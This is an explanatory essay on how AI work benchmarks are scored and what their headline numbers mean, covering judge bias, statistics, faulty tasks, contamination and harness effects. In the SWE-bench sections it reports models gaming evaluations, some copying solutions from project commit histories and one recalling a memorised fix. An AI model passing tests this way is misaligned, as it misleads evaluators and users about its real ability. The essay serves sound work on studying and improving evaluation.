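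*Xpertbench* reports 52% for this judge, which is its rate of agreement with experts minus its rate of disagreement. If every case is one or the other, the judge agreed 76% of the time and disagreed 24%. GDPval's 66% is a different measure from the 52%, and even the 76% isn't comparable with it, because the judges did different jobs on different tasks.

### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge may favour work from models by the same developer, perhaps because the style is familiar. The GDPval judge, which is an OpenAI model, gives some evidence of this. It agreed with experts less when it graded OpenAI's stronger models. Experts also agree with each other less about strong models, so this alone would prove little. But the judge came closest to matching the experts' own level of agreement on models from other companies, which suggests that it had a particular problem grading OpenAI's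 models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier research in which models favoured their own writing.

Other results give less reason to worry that judges favour their own model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded XpertBench and came last of the 14 models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged Vals AI's legal leaderboard, yet the best OpenAI model came twelfth and the best Anthropic model twenty-eighth. These rankings rule out favouritism strong enough to put a judge's family on top, but not a milder form, because no one knows where the models would have ranked with a neutral judge. Marking against yes-or-no criteria may also leave less room for a judge's preferences than choosing between two whole deliverables.

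The usual precaution is a panel of judges from different developers. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 has three, from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and each one marks every criterion. Artificial Analysis found minimal bias when it checked whether the judges favoured their own model families. The panel is an improvement on the version described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), which used a single Gemini model for all the marking. AA-Briefcase also has a panel of three, but only one judge decides each verdict. This spreads any favouritism across the results, but the judges cannot correct one another on a particular deliverable.

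A panel reduces favouritism without removing it. If each of the three judges on the legal panel mildly favoured models from its own family, one judge would favour an OpenAI model, but none would favour a Google or Chinese model. A panel doesn't reduce a bias that all its judges share, so if all three give higher scores to long, confident prose, the panel will too.

### When 66% is close to 71%

OpenAI's judge agrees with experts 66% of the time, which OpenAI presents as only five points below the 71% rate at which experts agree with each other. The gap in accuracy is larger, at about seven points, if we assume that there are no ties, that one deliverable in each pair really is better, and that graders make mistakes independently. Two experts will then agree 71% of the time if each is right about 82% of the time, since 0.82² + 0.18² is about 0.71. To agree with such experts 66% of the time,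 the judge has to be right about 75% of the time.

A judge that makes random mistakes may be good enough for comparing models over many tasks. Suppose model A's work really is better than the human's on 60% of tasks and model B's on 50%. If the judge is wrong a quarter of the time, it will give A about 55% (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) and B 50%. The gap has halved, but A is still ahead, and with enough tasks the judge will rank the models correctly without the months an expert panel would need.

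The judge is not good enough if its mistakes favour one side. If it comes from B's developer and adds six points to B's score, B gets 56% and overtakes A. More tasks won't help, because the bias affects all of them. Agreement could be 66% whether or not the mistakes favour one side, so the figure can't be used to detect the bias. This matters most in close contests between strong models, where GDPval's judge was least reliable on OpenAI's own work.

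The 66% figure is also not reassuring for someone who needs a single piece of work graded. An accounting firm that used such a judge to choose between two drafts would get the worse one about a quarter of the time. The risk grows if a developer uses the judge to improve the work it will later grade. Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 produce four versions of each deliverable and used another copy of GPT-5 to pick the best. Human experts can still grade the chosen version fairly, but a judge built from GPT-5 would be grading work that GPT-5 had already chosen, so its approval would be much weaker evidence of quality.

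## What the headline score means

Benchmark makers usually reduce hundreds of verdicts from graders to one headline number for each model. In 2026 these numbers included a win-or-tie rate of 84.9%, an Elo rating of 1866, a success rate of 19.3% and a time horizon of 27 hours. They support quite different claims about a model's work, and even two percentages may measure different things.

### Win-or-tie rates and "expert level"

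A model that performs as well as experts on GDPval would have a win-or-tie rate above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. If a model and an expert are equally good and graders call 20% of their contests a tie, each wins 40%, so the model's win-or-tie rate is 60%. A model with a rate of 50% and the same share of ties would win only 30% of contests and lose 50%.

Each contest compares the model's work with one piece of work by one professional. GDPval's professionals are experienced, but some of their colleagues are better, and clients can often choose whom to hire. If a leading auditor would beat GDPval's auditor in 80% of contests, a model that wins as often as it loses against GDPval's auditor would beat the leading auditor in roughly 20%, assuming the same qualities decide both contests.

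A win rate also doesn't show how much the quality of a model's work varies. Two models might each win half of their comparisons, one with work that is always slightly better or slightly worse than the professional's, and the other with work that is either brilliant or useless. Most managers would prefer the steadier model. About 29% of the ratings that experts gave GPT-5's losing deliverables were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the same share applied to a model that loses 15% of its comparisons, that model would produce very poor work about 4% of the time, or once in every 23 tasks. The human professionals presumably produce some very poor work too, but a win rate doesn't show how much.

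So a high rate is evidence that, on tasks like these, graders usually like the model's work at least as much as one experienced professional's. An employer may apply a different standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

### GDPval from 47.6% to 84.9%

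Claude Opus 4.1 led GDPval with 47.6% in September 2025. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026) reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In seven months, the best model went from losing more than half of its comparisons to losing 15%. The human deliverables did not improve during that time, so the higher scores are good evidence that models improved a great deal at the kind of task in GDPval.

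By April the scores were also bunching together. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, the more expensive Pro versions of both, and Claude Opus 4.7 all scored between 80% and 85%. GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5 but scored 2.6 points lower. OpenAI reports that early testers found GPT-5.5 Pro's answers significantly more comprehensive and accurate than GPT-5.4 Pro's, yet the two were only 0.3 points apart on GDPval. OpenAI has an obvious reason to pass on favourable comments, but GDPval may also have become less sensitive to improvement. Its practical maximum is probably below 100%, because graders make mistakes. If they chose the wrong deliverable one time in ten and called no ties, a model that did better work on every task would score 90%.

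Patwardhan and colleagues responded to this problem by arguing that a win rate has no upper limit, because the benchmark's makers can replace the human deliverables with those of stronger and stronger models. The score would then still distinguish the leading models, but it would no longer compare them with people. In GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's version of the benchmark, judges already compare models' deliverables with each other, and their comparisons produce an Elo rating.

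In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) listed GDPval-AA ratings but no win-or-tie rate. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced its next flagship, gave neither, as EconoTimes (2026) also noted. The announcement instead reported scores on other work benchmarks, including 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's GDPval-AA rating was about 45 points lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone who relied on OpenAI's results tables would have missed this decline, although it is reasonable to stop reporting a benchmark that is close to saturation.

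### Sampling error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of those its makers could have used, and another sample would produce a somewhat different score. For a model with a success rate of *p* on *n* tasks, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With 220 tasks and a rate of 50%, the margin is 6.6 percentage points either way.

This calculation assumes one verdict per task, but GDPval's graders gave nine. If all 1,980 verdicts were independent, the margin would be only 2.2 points. They aren't independent, because a task that suits a model will tend to produce several verdicts in its favour, so the true margin is between 2.2 and 6.6 points. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6%, which is 2.4 points short of half, a gap larger than the lower margin but smaller than the upper one.

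For a rate of 84.9% on 220 tasks, the margin of error is at most 4.7 points, so GPT-5.5's lead of 1.9 points over GPT-5.4 could easily be chance. Comparing the two models task by task would measure the lead more precisely, since both were tested on the same easy and hard tasks, but this requires each model's result on every task.

Results for single occupations are much less reliable. With five tasks per occupation, the formula gives a margin of 44 points. Suppose a model has an even chance of winning each task in all 44 occupations. In any one occupation, it has a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five tasks and the same chance of losing all five. On average, it will therefore win every task in one or two occupations and lose every task in one or two others. A newspaper could then report that AI outperforms concierges but does badly at law, even though the model is equally good at both. Having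 nine verdicts per task makes such extreme results rarer, but five tasks still aren't a fair sample of a lawyer's work.

The formula also assumes a random sample of tasks. GDPval asked experts to write tasks and then selected among them, so the uncertainty about how a model would do in the whole job is larger than the margin, by an amount that no formula gives.

### Elo ratings

Elo ratings come from chess. On the usual scale, a player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their games, with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64% and a lead of 200 to 76%.

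In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led GDPval-AA with a rating of 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. On the usual scale, a lead of 9 points means winning about 51% of contests. (This assumes that GDPval-AA follows the 400-point convention. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the ratings as "frozen & scaled", and a different scale would change the percentage.)

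The lead is also much smaller than its margin of error. Artificial Analysis gives margins of 26 points for Opus 5.5 and 25 for Muse Wonder Full. If the two errors are independent, the margin for the difference is √(26² + 25²), or about 36 points. Even Claude Fable 5.2, in sixth place with 1830, is close enough to the top for chance to explain the gap. Fable 5.2 gets that rating at maximum effort but 1753 at the "xhigh" setting, so the choice of setting can matter more than the choice between the leading models.

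Only differences between ratings are meaningful, so the makers have to fix the scale by giving one model an arbitrary rating. Artificial Analysis sets a DeepSeek model to 1600 on GDPval-AA, and a medium-effort version of GPT-5.5 to 1000 on AA-Briefcase, its benchmark of long business projects. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has similar ratings on the two benchmarks, 1838 on GDPval-AA and 1811 on AA-Briefcase, but it is 238 points above the reference model on the first and 811 points above on the second.

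The size of the gap between two models' ratings also depends on the statistical method used to fit them. When Artificial Analysis adopted a new formula for AA-Briefcase, the ratings shifted but the order of the models stayed largely the same.

Artificial Analysis converts AA-Briefcase ratings to percentages for its Intelligence Index by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1811 becomes 65.6%, which is neither the share of tasks it passed nor the share of contests it won. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, so a 100-point gain in rating, enough for a model to beat its earlier version in 64% of contests, raises its index score by only 0.75 points.

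### Rubric averages and success rates

OpenAI reports a score of 41.4% for GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench, a test of workflows in simulated office software, while Artificial Analysis reports 69%. The two results are probably consistent, because the 69% is the average share of objectives met. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra completed 41.6% of workflows in full, which is almost the same as OpenAI's figure. Grok 4.6 came second to Astra in Artificial Analysis's results, with 67%, but would seem far ahead if that score were compared with OpenAI's 41.4% for Astra.

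An average rubric score shows how fully a typical deliverable met the graders' criteria. GPT-6 Astra's length-adjusted score was 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 health conversations. That score doesn't show what share of its replies were good enough to send to a patient, because the same average could come from replies that all had moderate gaps or from a mixture of excellent and dangerous ones.

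A success rate counts finished pieces of work, but the benchmark's makers decide what counts as a success. On Harvey LAB-AA, a legal benchmark with a panel of three judges, the score for each task is the share of judges who found that the work met every criterion. A score of 30% on its 120 tasks could mean that all three judges passed 36 tasks, or that two of the three passed 54 and no judge passed any of the rest. In the second case, a firm might doubt whether any of the work was fully acceptable.

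Most success rates also average over attempts, which hides whether a model is consistent. A predictable model that always passes the same 80% of tasks and an erratic one with an 80% chance of passing each task both score 80%. If each model does every task five times, the predictable one passes all five attempts on 80% of tasks, while the erratic one does so on only 33% (0.8^5). Artificial Analysis uses this stricter count for its data-analysis benchmark. The predictable model is much easier to use because its users can learn which tasks to do themselves, whereas users of the erratic one have to check all of its work.

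### Time horizons

METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. It calls this length the model's *time horizon*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) estimates horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new and harder set of tasks. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR estimates that horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months.

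The 27 hours are the time a person would need, and a model may take far less. By definition, the model fails half of the jobs of that length, so someone can't leave it alone with a three-day job and expect it to succeed.

Suppose a job is a series of equally risky hours, and the model has to get through all of them without a fatal mistake. A 50% chance of completing a 27-hour job implies a 97.5% chance of getting through each hour. The same model would have a 90% chance of completing a job that takes a person about four hours, and a 99% chance only if the job takes less than 25 minutes. Real jobs differ from this because some parts are riskier than others and a model can catch its own mistakes. But an employer who needs 99% reliability should expect a far shorter horizon than the headline figure.

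METR's tasks are also largely about software, and the 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers. The figure is strong evidence that models can now do some very long programming jobs, but weaker evidence that they can do a 27-hour audit. Much of the work in an audit is deciding what to look at, and a program can't check whether the auditor chose well.

### Tasks chosen because models fail them

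The best model scored 12% when SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on 1 November 2026. Kan and colleagues had looked for tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, so the low score partly reflects how they chose the tasks.

If a model reliably does 700 of a firm's 1,000 assignments and succeeds at each of the other 300 a tenth of the time, its success rate across the whole firm is 73%. A benchmark made from only the hard 300 would give it 10%. Both figures are correct, but a GDPx score resembles the 10%, which doesn't describe the firm's work as a whole.

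By 26 November the top score was 19.3%, for OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9%. If all 206 tasks count equally, the top score rose by about 15 tasks in less than four weeks, and Astra led Fable by about six tasks. Carbon led Gemini 4 Neon, which scored 10.1%, by less than two tasks.

Scores on a benchmark of this kind can rise quickly while people in most workplaces notice little difference. Many of the tasks are just beyond what current models can do, so a modest improvement may bring a lot of them within reach at once. All-or-nothing grading magnifies the effect. Suppose a deliverable has to meet 50 criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. The model will pass about 8% of tasks, but if it improves to 97% per criterion, it will pass about 22%. The score nearly triples,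 while someone correcting the model's drafts would find an average of 1.5 faults in each instead of 2.5.

Choosing tasks by trial can also make later scores rise even if the model has not improved. Suppose the makers run a model five times on each candidate task and keep the task if the model succeeds no more than once. A task that the model solves 30% of the time has a 53% chance of being kept. In the benchmark, the model will still solve it 30% of the time, which is higher than the 20% or less recorded in the trials.

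If a model's success rate on the imaginary firm's hard assignments rises from 10% to 20%, its overall rate rises from 73% to 76%. Staff who work only on the 700 easier assignments would see no benefit. A chip designer might see a very large benefit if the model can now solve the one problem that had been intractable, and Kan and colleagues have this sort of customer in mind.

Tasks can also be too hard to be informative. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, so those scores didn't separate good models from bad ones. Nor do they prove that the models had no ability. GDPx has an average of 19 tasks per field. With one attempt at each, a model that could solve one such task in ten would still score zero about 14% of the time. To get more information from these fields, Kan and colleagues also publish a ranking that gives partial credit in them.

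### Why the rankings disagree

GDPval-AA and GDPx rank the leading models differently. In the table below, the GDPval-AA ranking lists each effort setting of a model separately, as the benchmark's leaderboard does.

| Model | GDPval-AA v2.1, late November | GDPx, 26 November unless stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1st, 1866 | 12% (1st at launch) |
| Muse Wonder Full | 2nd, 1857 | Below 10.9% |
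| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6th, 1830 | 2nd, 16.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 14th, 1733 | 5th, 10.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not in the top 15 | 1st, 19.3% |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index and Opus 5.5 scored about 21%. On GDPval-AA, however, Opus 5.5 scored higher than Fable 5.2.

The order of the top six on GDPval-AA could be due to chance, but the absence of any OpenAI model from the top 15 probably isn't. The entry in fifteenth place has 1730 points, 136 fewer than Opus 5.5, so it would be expected to win about 31% of contests between them. Yet Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second to Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index, an overall index that does not include GDPval-AA.

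Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the work. GDPx itself had several winners at launch. Opus 5.5 led in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design, GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and in using AI to improve AI, and Gemini 4 Carbon was narrowly ahead in software engineering. Three weeks later, Kan and colleagues described the new overall leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, as bad at software engineering. A software company that bought the model at the top of the list could have made a poor choice. (Safety filters that block some tasks also affect GDPx's order.)

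But models can also rank differently on benchmarks of similar work. GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase both consist largely of office work, and Artificial Analysis runs both. GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points lower than GPT-5.6 Sol on GDPval-AA but about 90 points higher on AA-Briefcase. AA-Briefcase rates analysis and presentation separately and also grades work against a rubric. Astra did better than Sol on analysis and the rubric but worse on presentation. If GDPval-AA's judges give more weight to appearance, as some of GDPval's human graders seem to have done, that could explain why Astra scored lower than Sol there.

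Astra may also have done less work on the GDPval tasks. It averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra may have stopped before checking and polishing its deliverables, but a more efficient model would also take fewer turns.

Task difficulty probably matters too. A judge has to choose on layout and clarity when several models get a stage plot right, but a neat diagram doesn't make up for the errors when most models get a chip design wrong. The two benchmarks may therefore reward different qualities even where they cover the same field.

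Kan and colleagues make a similar argument about public opinion. In November, many people on social media were criticising GPT-6.2 Astra and praising Gemini 4 Neon, while GDPx put Astra far ahead. Kan and colleagues think that few of these people work on problems hard enough to reveal the difference, and that their opinions mostly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. That is plausible, but at launch the team had been pleased that GDPx's ranking matched its own impressions. If impressions that agree with a benchmark are evidence for it, those that disagree should be treated as some evidence against it.

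Pleasantness also matters in practice to someone who works with a model all day. A consultant who needs presentable slides has good reason to check GDPval-AA, where appearance probably affects the scores. An engineer with a problem that no model has solved would learn more from GDPx, if it has enough tasks in the engineer's field.

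## Score changes that do not reflect ability

Terminal-Bench tests how well agents work from a command line. When its makers corrected 31% of the tasks, every model's score rose by 6 to 12 points, according to a thread on Backlist, a site that collects popular posts. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points without any change to the model. The faults had survived human review, which averaged three hours per task according to Gabor's *Every Benchmark is Broken*.

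Faulty tasks are one reason a score can be a poor guide to ability. The model may also have been trained on the tasks or on similar ones, the tester may have used different software, or a safety filter may have stopped the model from attempting the tasks.

### Wrong answers in the key

*Humanity's Last Exam* admitted only questions that leading models got wrong, and a rule like that raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 5% of the questions that specialists submit have a wrong answer in the key, and models can answer 80% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 submissions, 190 sound questions pass the filter (20% of 950). Nearly all of the 50 faulty ones also pass, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. The faulty share therefore rises from 5% to about 21%.

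In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and independent specialists to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's article *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* attributes this partly to the review process, in which experts spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full.

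The exam's organisers later ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%. Both groups had a stake in the result, since FutureHouse was demonstrating a product and the organisers were defending their exam, but even the lower estimate is large enough to matter.

If 18% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 82%, and if 29% are wrong, it scores 71%. To score higher, a model has to give some of the same wrong answers as the key. This could happen by luck, or because the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the question. Neither is likely to happen often on difficult questions with many possible answers, so a score well above these limits suggests that the model had access to the key.

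Wrong answer keys also lower the scores of good models more than those of bad ones. If 29% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers 10% of the questions correctly loses about 3 points, while one that answers 90% correctly loses about 26, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 57.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* described a new version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest group, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. If every fault had caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62%. OpenAI later reported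 a Tier 4 score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra, which might well have scored lower on the old version.

Strong models now make benchmark errors much easier to find. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study in which two University of Colorado researchers tested 12 models from three companies on 5,406 of MMLU's multiple-choice questions. In 69 cases, the models' shared answer conflicted with the key. The key was wrong in 63 of those cases, and the models were right in 61. Researchers at Stanford HAI look for questions that unusually many models get wrong, then have a language model screen them before people review them. Across nine benchmarks, more than eight in ten of the questions they flagged had real flaws.

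### How SWE-bench Verified got a ceiling

Work benchmarks have faulty tests more often than faulty answer keys. SWE-bench Verified was an attempt to fix an earlier benchmark. To build it, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 software repair tasks in 2024 and kept 500. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The company's o3 model had failed to consistently solve 138 of the 500 tasks in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests required details that were not in the request. For example, one task is to make a program recognise type hints in Python code, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that gives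 the function any other name fails.

Other tests checked for work that the request didn't mention. One request describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often repaired the described fault and failed the tests for the other two.

If all 82 faulty tasks are impossible to pass honestly, the highest honest score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Digital Applied's *SWE-bench in 2026* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 led the benchmark in June 2026 with 95.0%. That is 475 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty tasks.

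Some of those passes may have been good guesses. `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets annotations, and a model that knows a project's habits might choose it unprompted. OpenAI's engineers also described the tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, which leaves room for a few correct guesses. But OpenAI found that its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and that in one of them the model was remembering the published fix. The tests for that task required a parameter called `edit_only` that the request did not ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that this parameter had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software.

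The strict tests lowered scores, while having seen the tasks before raised them. A score of 80% could come from a model that was excellent at engineering and had never seen the tasks, or from a weaker model that had seen many of them.

OpenAI's choice of tasks also limits what the audit could find. Auditing tasks that a model fails is a good way to find tests that are too strict, but tests that are too lax let models pass, so they would mostly be among the 362 tasks that nobody audited. A developer also has more reason to look for faults that lower its scores than for faults that raise them.

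OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement. Its next audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for faults that could raise scores as well as faults that could lower them. The report estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. An automated review with human supervision found 200 broken tasks, while a panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%). The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks was a test so weak that an incomplete repair could pass.

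That leaves about 25% of tasks in which the fault would mostly make good work fail, so the highest score possible without guessing or copying is about 75%. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the score above 75% may again come from lucky guesses. But The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of every past change. Those histories were in the project folder, so a model could copy an answer without having memorized it.

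The usual remedy is to correct the tasks and publish a new version. Scores on the new version cannot be compared with old ones, as happened with Terminal-Bench, so testers have to rerun earlier models before they can measure progress. Someone also has to look for the faults. In October 2026, Epoch AI began publishing reviews of other organisations' benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes the reviews as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels that benchmark "Flawed". Later that month, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced verdicts on four more benchmarks, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". Another four benchmarks had not disclosed enough for a verdict.

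### Tasks that models have seen

Contamination is hard to avoid when a benchmark consists of public material. SWE-bench's repairs come from open-source projects, whose code and discussions are a standard part of training data. To find out what three models remembered, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the request for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identification number, produced the corrected line of code and its line numbers.

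This proves that the models had seen the tasks but does not measure how much this raised their scores. Measuring that requires new tasks of the same kind and difficulty, which are hard to find. Epoch AI's researchers compared results on a video game and its sequel. *Slay the Spire* is nearly a decade old, so models have been trained on a lot of text about it, while *Slay the Spire 2* came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra, playing at the hardest difficulty, won 17% of its runs in the old game and 35% in the new one.

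The sequel's hardest setting is easier. The best human players win an estimated 85% of games in the original and 95% in the sequel. Their odds of winning (wins divided by losses) are about 3.4 times better in the sequel, while Astra's are 2.6 times better. Astra may therefore have had a small advantage in the original, which its training data described, though the human figures are too rough to be sure. Its skill clearly did not come from memory alone. This is reassuring for games but less so for repairs, because a repair that appears word for word in the training data is easier to copy than a strategy.

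GDPval's main results come from 220 tasks whose requests and reference files OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI recommends GDPval's approach because experts write the tasks privately, but anyone can now download these 220. A model that has seen a request many times in training must still do the work, such as drawing a stage plot. The greater risk is that a developer trains its model on similar tasks until it gets good at them.

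### Practising for the test

Developers often train models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt and adjusts toward whatever scored well. Each task needs files, tools and a way of grading. A work benchmark needs the same parts, so a company that can make training tasks can also make benchmarks. Kan and colleagues largely credit start-ups that make these training environments for better specialist benchmarks. Mercor, for example, sells training data and publishes benchmarks.

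A developer can buy training data on contract drafting from a company that later grades its model on contract drafting. This can raise the model's score even if no test task leaks, because experts who work on both the data and the benchmark tend to set similar problems and look for similar things in the answers. The seller benefits commercially from a hard benchmark, because low scores show developers a weakness that its data can correct, and later from rising scores, because they suggest that the data worked. None of this is evidence that any company has sold its own test tasks, but it does mean that the companies that know professional work best are seldom neutral about the results.

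*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) compares a model trained to a benchmark with a high-school student taught to the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The comparison is fair for some kinds of practice. A model might learn that graders like a summary on the first page and a coloured header row, which would raise its score without improving its calculations. Similarly, learning the `edit_only` parameter doesn't help in any other project.

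But much of what a model learns from practice tasks is how to do the job, just as a trainee gets better at drawing stage plots by drawing 500 of them. A model that learns from mock audits to reconcile the totals before writing the report will do so in a real audit too. Practice builds useful skills when the tasks vary as much as the real work does and the grader rewards what a client would pay for.

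Training a model on the kind of task a benchmark contains can make its score less informative about other work, even when the model really improves and the benchmark's tasks stay the same. Suppose a model completes half of all contract tasks and half of all tasks involving wills. Its score on contracts is then a good estimate of its performance on wills. After its developer trains it on thousands of contracts, it completes 80% of the contract tasks but still only half of those involving wills. Someone who treats the contract score as a measure of legal work in general will now overestimate the model's performance on wills by 30 percentage points.

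A tester could check whether a gain in score reflects greater ability by changing something a professional would hardly notice, such as the file format, the house style or the graders. If the gain disappears, it came from learning the particular test.

Many benchmark makers have responded by keeping tasks secret. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis doubled the weight of private material in its Intelligence Index to 40% to make the index harder to game. Keeping tasks private stops models from learning the answers in advance, but it does little to stop a developer from buying similar tasks to train on, especially if the company that sells them also makes the benchmark's tasks.

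Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. FutureHouse could check *Humanity's Last Exam* because its questions were public. FrontierMath has published only 12 of its 338 problems, so outsiders depended on Epoch AI to find the faults in 42% of the old version and must trust its corrections. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. That access does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but its competitors have no comparable access, and no one outside the two organisations can easily check what effect it had. A reasonable compromise would be to let a few independent reviewers inspect private tasks if they agree to keep them confidential.

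### The software around the model

A tester's choices affect the score even when the tasks are sound and new. The Decoder reports that the same model scored from 74% to 80% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science exam, depending on the settings. Agents' scores vary more because the harness also determines which tools they have. Epoch AI found that switching the harness changed GPT-5's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

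The most dramatic case is ARC-AGI-3, a puzzle benchmark that puts a model in unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions and scores it on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that model's results in two harnesses from the benchmark's organisers. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

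| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter at no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best result was also cheaper, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

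OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines why GPT-5.6 Sol played the benchmark's games badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages instead of deleting them raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced a sixth as much output.

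Comparing scores from different harnesses can badly exaggerate progress. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which reduces the improvement over Sol from 92 points to a still enormous 55.

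Which of Astra's two scores is more relevant depends on how the model is used. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings in its own products. This is right for people who work in ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex, and the 99.9% score is the better guide to the results they will get. A bank may instead use software that switches between several companies' models through one plain interface. If that software discards the model's reasoning between steps, the bank's results could be closer to 62.7%.

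The same test applies to the 5 points that GPT-5 gained on GDPval from better instructions. Patwardhan and colleagues found that, with those instructions, the share of agents that inspected their deliverables as images rose from 15% to 97%, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Any office could easily copy the instructions, so the higher score reflects performance that users can get. But an employee who types a request and accepts the first result will get the performance reflected in the lower score, unless the product supplies the instructions.

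A developer could keep adjusting the harness until the benchmark score went up, without improving the model. Epoch AI warns of this risk and suggests using a standard harness to compare models. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* follows that approach, giving every model the same simple command-line tools. The choice of harness can make a large difference. Digital Applied puts the gap between Anthropic's own scores on SWE-Bench Pro and those from a standardised harness at 17.3 points. A common harness is fair in that every model gets the same tools, but it favours models that need little help from the harness.

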